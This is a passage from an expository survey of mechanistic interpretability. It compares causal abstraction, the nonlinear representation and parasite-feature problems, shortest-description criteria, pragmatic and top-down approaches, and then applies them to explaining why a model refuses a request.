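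The criteria conflict, and nobody has said how much accuracy to give up for readability. For circuits alone, Mueller and colleagues list five measures of success: faithfulness, generalisation to unfamiliar inputs, completeness, the absence of unnecessary parts, and readability. Researchers also use faithfulness in two senses. Some want a circuit to reproduce everything the model does, including the parts that work against the right answer, while others only want it to perform the task. The six weight pieces that complete "The princess lost" make "her" more likely than the whole model does, so they do very well by the second standard and badly by the first.

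### Matching the variables of an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a stricter test. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) ask when a simple algorithm faithfully describes what a network does. Under this rule, a unit is right if changing it affects the network the same way that changing the matching variable affects the algorithm.

The researcher first writes the algorithm down as a graph of variables. As in distributed alignment search, they then swap values between a base input $x_B$ and a source input $x_A$. In the algorithm, they swap one variable $v$. In the network, an invertible function $\phi$, called an *alignment map*, rewrites the activation $h$ as a new list of coordinates $z = \phi(h)$. The researcher replaces the chosen coordinates $z_i$ with their values from the source, converts the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and lets the network finish. The algorithm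 is an abstraction of the network if the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs:

$$N\big(x_B;\; z_i \leftarrow z_i(x_A)\big) = A\big(x_B;\; v \leftarrow v(x_A)\big)$$

The map $\phi$ determines the unit. If $\phi$ leaves the activation unchanged, the units are the activation's original coordinates, such as neurons. If $\phi$ is a rotation, they are directions and subspaces. If $\phi$ can be any invertible function, a unit can be almost any curved or tangled set of activations. One can test a dictionary latent or a weight piece similarly, by swapping its value between two runs.

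Locating a variable in the network requires a separate block of coordinates for each variable of the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between outputs is not enough by itself.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The definition does not require $\phi$ to be simple, and this is a serious problem. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as with text, and that different inputs always give different activations. It also assumes that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

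Roughly, the proof works because the activation still identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. For each input, it writes the value of the algorithm's variable into the chosen coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map produces an activation from which the network gives the algorithm's answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

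Sutter and colleagues trained such nonlinear maps in practice, on language models with 31 to 410 million weights, using the task of deciding whether Mary or John receives the drink. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. The maps reached 100% accuracy on swaps even in models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that gets the answers right.

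Restricting $\phi$ to linear functions removes this problem. The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training, whereas a linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. A measure of what a model has learned should rise as the model learns, as the linear map's accuracy did. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify this intuition, and they recommend deciding case by case whether linear storage is plausible.

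The restriction would be a mistake if models stored their variables nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of this in a pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have nonlinear "onion" representations. A linear map can pick out the plane that contains the circle of weekdays, so the circle is not a counterexample.

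Testing on unfamiliar inputs is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Their earlier tests used new sentences with familiar names, so holding out sentences alone would not have revealed the failure.

### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear map can also pass the test by joining two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output.

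Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first determines the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". The second represents gender and has no effect on the verb. "The man" gives (−1, −3) and "the woman" gives (−1, 3), so the model correctly outputs "is" for both. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, we replace the base's component along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ with the source's. This adds (3, 3) to the base and gives (2, 0), so the model outputs "are". The experiment seems to confirm that feminine subjects take plural verbs, even though the model outputs "is" for "the woman".

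The researchers produced this effect in a real model, Pythia 1B, by rotating the activation and then applying a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. Rotation alone had a weaker effect. They also proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs are separated clearly enough, and that rotations can fail in the same way under stricter conditions. The method resembles the interpretability illusion described by Makelov and colleagues, but here the model may normally use both directions, for different purposes.

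The carried 1 in addition is more worrying than the gender rule, which nobody would believe. It is a sensible hypothesis that benchmark researchers had proposed. Rotations had failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map appeared to succeed. When Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions the map had found, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the dimensions the map found, because other parts of the model could have compensated. But Sutter and colleagues could also use the same separation of inputs to shift answers by amounts other than ten, and a genuine carry should change the sum only by ten.

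Plotting the two dimensions provided a further check. The direction that separated the inputs lined up with the direction that changed the output for real subject-verb agreement, but the two were perpendicular for the gender rule and the carried 1. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) adds the precaution of changing several variables at once to test for interactions that single swaps miss. It treats this and similar checks as ways to reduce, but not necessarily eliminate, the problem of contrived maps.

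### The shortest description

Someone without a candidate algorithm can still prefer the units that describe a network most briefly. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream of GPT-2 small equally well. One has 16,384 latents with 50 active at a time, and the other has 1,048,576 with 20 active. The number of bits needed to say which latents are active is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices:

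$$\log_2\binom{16{,}384}{50} \approx 486, \qquad \log_2\binom{1{,}048{,}576}{20} \approx 339$$

The larger dictionary gives the shorter description, but reading that description requires the dictionary. Storing each latent's direction takes 12,288 bits (768 numbers at 16 bits each). The description must also include the strength of each active latent, which takes 8 bits here.

| | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
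|---|---|---|
| Naming the active latents | 486 bits | 339 bits |
| Their strengths | 400 bits | 160 bits |
| Total for each activation | 886 bits | 499 bits |
| The dictionary itself | 201 million bits | 12.9 billion bits |

The larger dictionary saves 387 bits per activation, so it makes up for its size after about 33 million activations. For a shorter text, the smaller dictionary takes fewer bits in total. Counting the dictionary's bits also rules out having one latent for every activation, since writing down each latent would take as many bits as writing down the activation itself.

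Under this rule, whether a network's coloured shapes are six features or nine depends on the code as well as on the network. If all strengths are fixed, naming two active latents out of six takes 3.9 bits, and naming one out of nine takes 3.2. The three extra directions take 36,864 bits to describe, so the nine combinations give the shorter description after about 50,000 shapes. But a more efficient code would use the fact that every shape has exactly one colour. There are then nine possibilities in both cases, so both take 3.2 bits and the six separate features always give the shorter description.

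The choice of unit also depends on what one is describing. A description of activations must include everything in them, even properties that no later layer uses. For outputs, the shortest description may leave out the network's internals. If a network adds correctly, "it adds" describes its outputs perfectly, whether it carries digits or uses Fourier transforms. A description of the weights is shorter if its units are pieces that the model reuses on many inputs, because one needs to write each piece down only once. Neurons are a good unit if the reader already has the weights, because they need no extra dictionary. But listing the values of all 3,072 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 small at 8 bits each takes about 24,600 bits per token.

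Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in their own method. Sparse dictionaries are meant to give short descriptions of activations, while the weight pieces in their method are meant to give short descriptions of the parameters needed on each input. They want a short description of the computation, and regard the length of the parameter description as only a proxy for this. They suggest that a future method could let the reader choose a cut-off, so that one decomposition could give either a brief, rough account of an answer or a longer, more exact one. Choosing the cut-off would again require some idea of what the description is for.

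### Whatever serves the task

Pragmatists start from that purpose. Joshi and colleagues describe a recent shift towards *pragmatic interpretability*, in which researchers try to improve measurable results on a task and worry less about explaining the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar choice in March 2025 when it gave sparse autoencoders less priority. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reports that the team had found its results disappointing, and that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

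The same argument appears in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a researchers' dialogue from soon after Bricken and colleagues published their first dictionaries. One participant wanted the field to do something useful with its methods and compare the results with those of other approaches. Success in varied circumstances could then justify trusting a method even if nobody understood how it worked.

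The same unit need not be best for every task. A team could monitor requests with a linear probe, look for particular phrases with latents, and reduce an unwanted behaviour by editing neurons. This approach also keeps researchers from spending years on units that are elegant but have no practical use. Joshi and colleagues favour causal standards, but they acknowledge that concepts extracted from a model have helped chess grandmasters improve.

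However, a unit chosen for a known task can miss things nobody thought to look for. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a network trained on the game Othello. Researchers first assumed that it tracked which squares held black pieces and which held white. Others later found that it tracks the current player's pieces and the opponent's pieces, so its representation of a given piece switches every turn.

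Suppose a square's reading is 1 when it holds the current player's piece and −1 when it holds the opponent's. A black piece then reads 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, and a white piece reads the reverse. If both turns are equally common, the readings for each color average to zero. A researcher who subtracts the average for white from the average for black gets zero, even though the network represents the board accurately.

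A finding that holds on one set of inputs may also not hold on others. Joshi and colleagues cite circuits that work on test prompts but break on different ones, and probes that predict a property accurately but give directions that do not steer the model reliably. They distinguish three claims about refusal. A probe can show that an activation predicts whether the model will refuse. Changing the activation can show that it affects refusals on the prompts tested. Neither result establishes the third claim, which is about what would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it answered. Someone investigating a real failure often wants to know this, but answering it requires stronger assumptions.

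### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the search for small parts is misguided from the start, because a large model is a *complex system*, in which many components interact weakly and nonlinearly. Meteorologists do not forecast weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space rather than the next.

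They also argue that a leading model is probably too large to explain briefly. Its weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a paragraph, which would mean compressing the model by more than a billion to one. If that were possible, they reason, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Compression would also discard the rare cases where no simple rule works, which are often the dangerous ones.

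They support the argument with earlier studies. In one, saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of a network's layers. In another, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. In a third, researchers took months to find the components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, and those components worked less well after a slight change of format.

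Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer *representation engineering*, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty. They point out that removing entire layers often leaves a model's overall behaviour intact, so the organisation between components may matter more than any single component.

Geiger and colleagues agree that neural networks resemble the weather or an economy and that we need higher-level variables to understand them. The comparison with weather is imperfect, though, because nobody can measure every molecule in the atmosphere, or move one and run the day again, while researchers can do the equivalent in a neural network with perfect accuracy. Researchers who work from the top down can therefore still check the details, by testing whether a high-level variable summarises what happens underneath.

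The argument from size is strongest against a single short explanation of a whole model. Explaining a particular behaviour may take much less. In the sparse-weight model of Gao and colleagues, for example, nine connections are enough to close a string in Python code. Olah's point about operating systems applies here too. An explanation can also cover some rare cases, since Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict unusual errors. But their model was very small, so this success is little evidence about models with terabytes of weights.

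The evidence on how much a named part explains is less favourable to the field. The participants in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* discussed *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. One participant took these heads as proof that models have real structure, but estimated that replacing them with a program that only continues repeated sequences would recover only 10% to 20% of what they contribute. Their best example was a head in GPT-2 small that discourages copying. Researchers could account for 77% of its effect, or 30% to 40% with a more specific explanation.

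One participant thought units would need to explain about 99% of a model's performance. They roughly estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, and could leave out whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous. The other participant replied that the two models may differ mainly in a few crucial places, which a partial explanation could still cover, and that ablation itself causes some of the loss. The 99% standard seems right for certifying that a model contains nothing harmful, but too strict for finding out what caused one answer.

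Representation engineering also requires choosing a unit. A pattern across many neurons is usually a direction or a subspace, which have the limits already described. Sutter and colleagues suspect that a probe's direction could also steer an unrelated output by chance, which would make it look like a cause when it is not.

### Why did the model refuse?

Mueller and colleagues begin their survey with a question we can use to try out all these rules. When a model refuses a request, is it responding to harm in the request, or to something that often accompanies harm, such as the mention of a particular demographic group?

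If the goal decides the unit, the researcher should train a subspace for each of the two hypotheses already named. Testing heads or layers could show where the refusal arises but probably not which hypothesis is right. Dictionary latents would make more sense if neither hypothesis seemed likely, because they might suggest a cause that nobody had considered.

Causal abstraction requires the researcher to write two algorithms, one in which harm determines refusal and one in which the mention of a group does. The researcher needs harmful and harmless requests, each with and without a mention of a group, since otherwise the two variables would change together. Even then, a parasite feature could easily arise. The model surely represents whether a request mentions a group, and it probably has a direction that controls refusal. A linear map could join the two, so both algorithms might pass the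 swap test. The researcher should therefore also remove the group subspace and check whether any refusals disappear.

To apply the shortest-description criterion, suppose that the rule "refuse harmful requests" wrongly predicts 50 of 1,000 responses, and that adding "or requests that mention the group" reduces the errors to ten. Listing the exceptions takes about 282 bits under the simple rule and 78 under the longer one, so the longer rule gives a shorter total description if the extra condition takes fewer than 204 bits to state. However, this describes the model's outputs, and the real cause might be something else that accompanies the group. A description of the activations would include the group even if it didn't affect refusals, because the model represents it either way.

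A pragmatist would try a probe, some neurons and some latents, and keep whichever best reduced wrongful refusals on new requests without making the model answer harmful ones. Someone working from the top down might start without looking inside the model. They could write pairs of requests that differ only in whether they mention the group, and compare how often the model refuses, to see whether the mention matters for those requests. They could then look for an overall representation of harm and check whether mentioning the group raises it.

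The rules conflict if the group subspace passes the swap test but removing it changes no refusals. A researcher who wants to know why the model refused should reject that subspace. One who only wants fewer wrongful refusals could still use it, if pushing activations along it works on requests unlike those used to find it.
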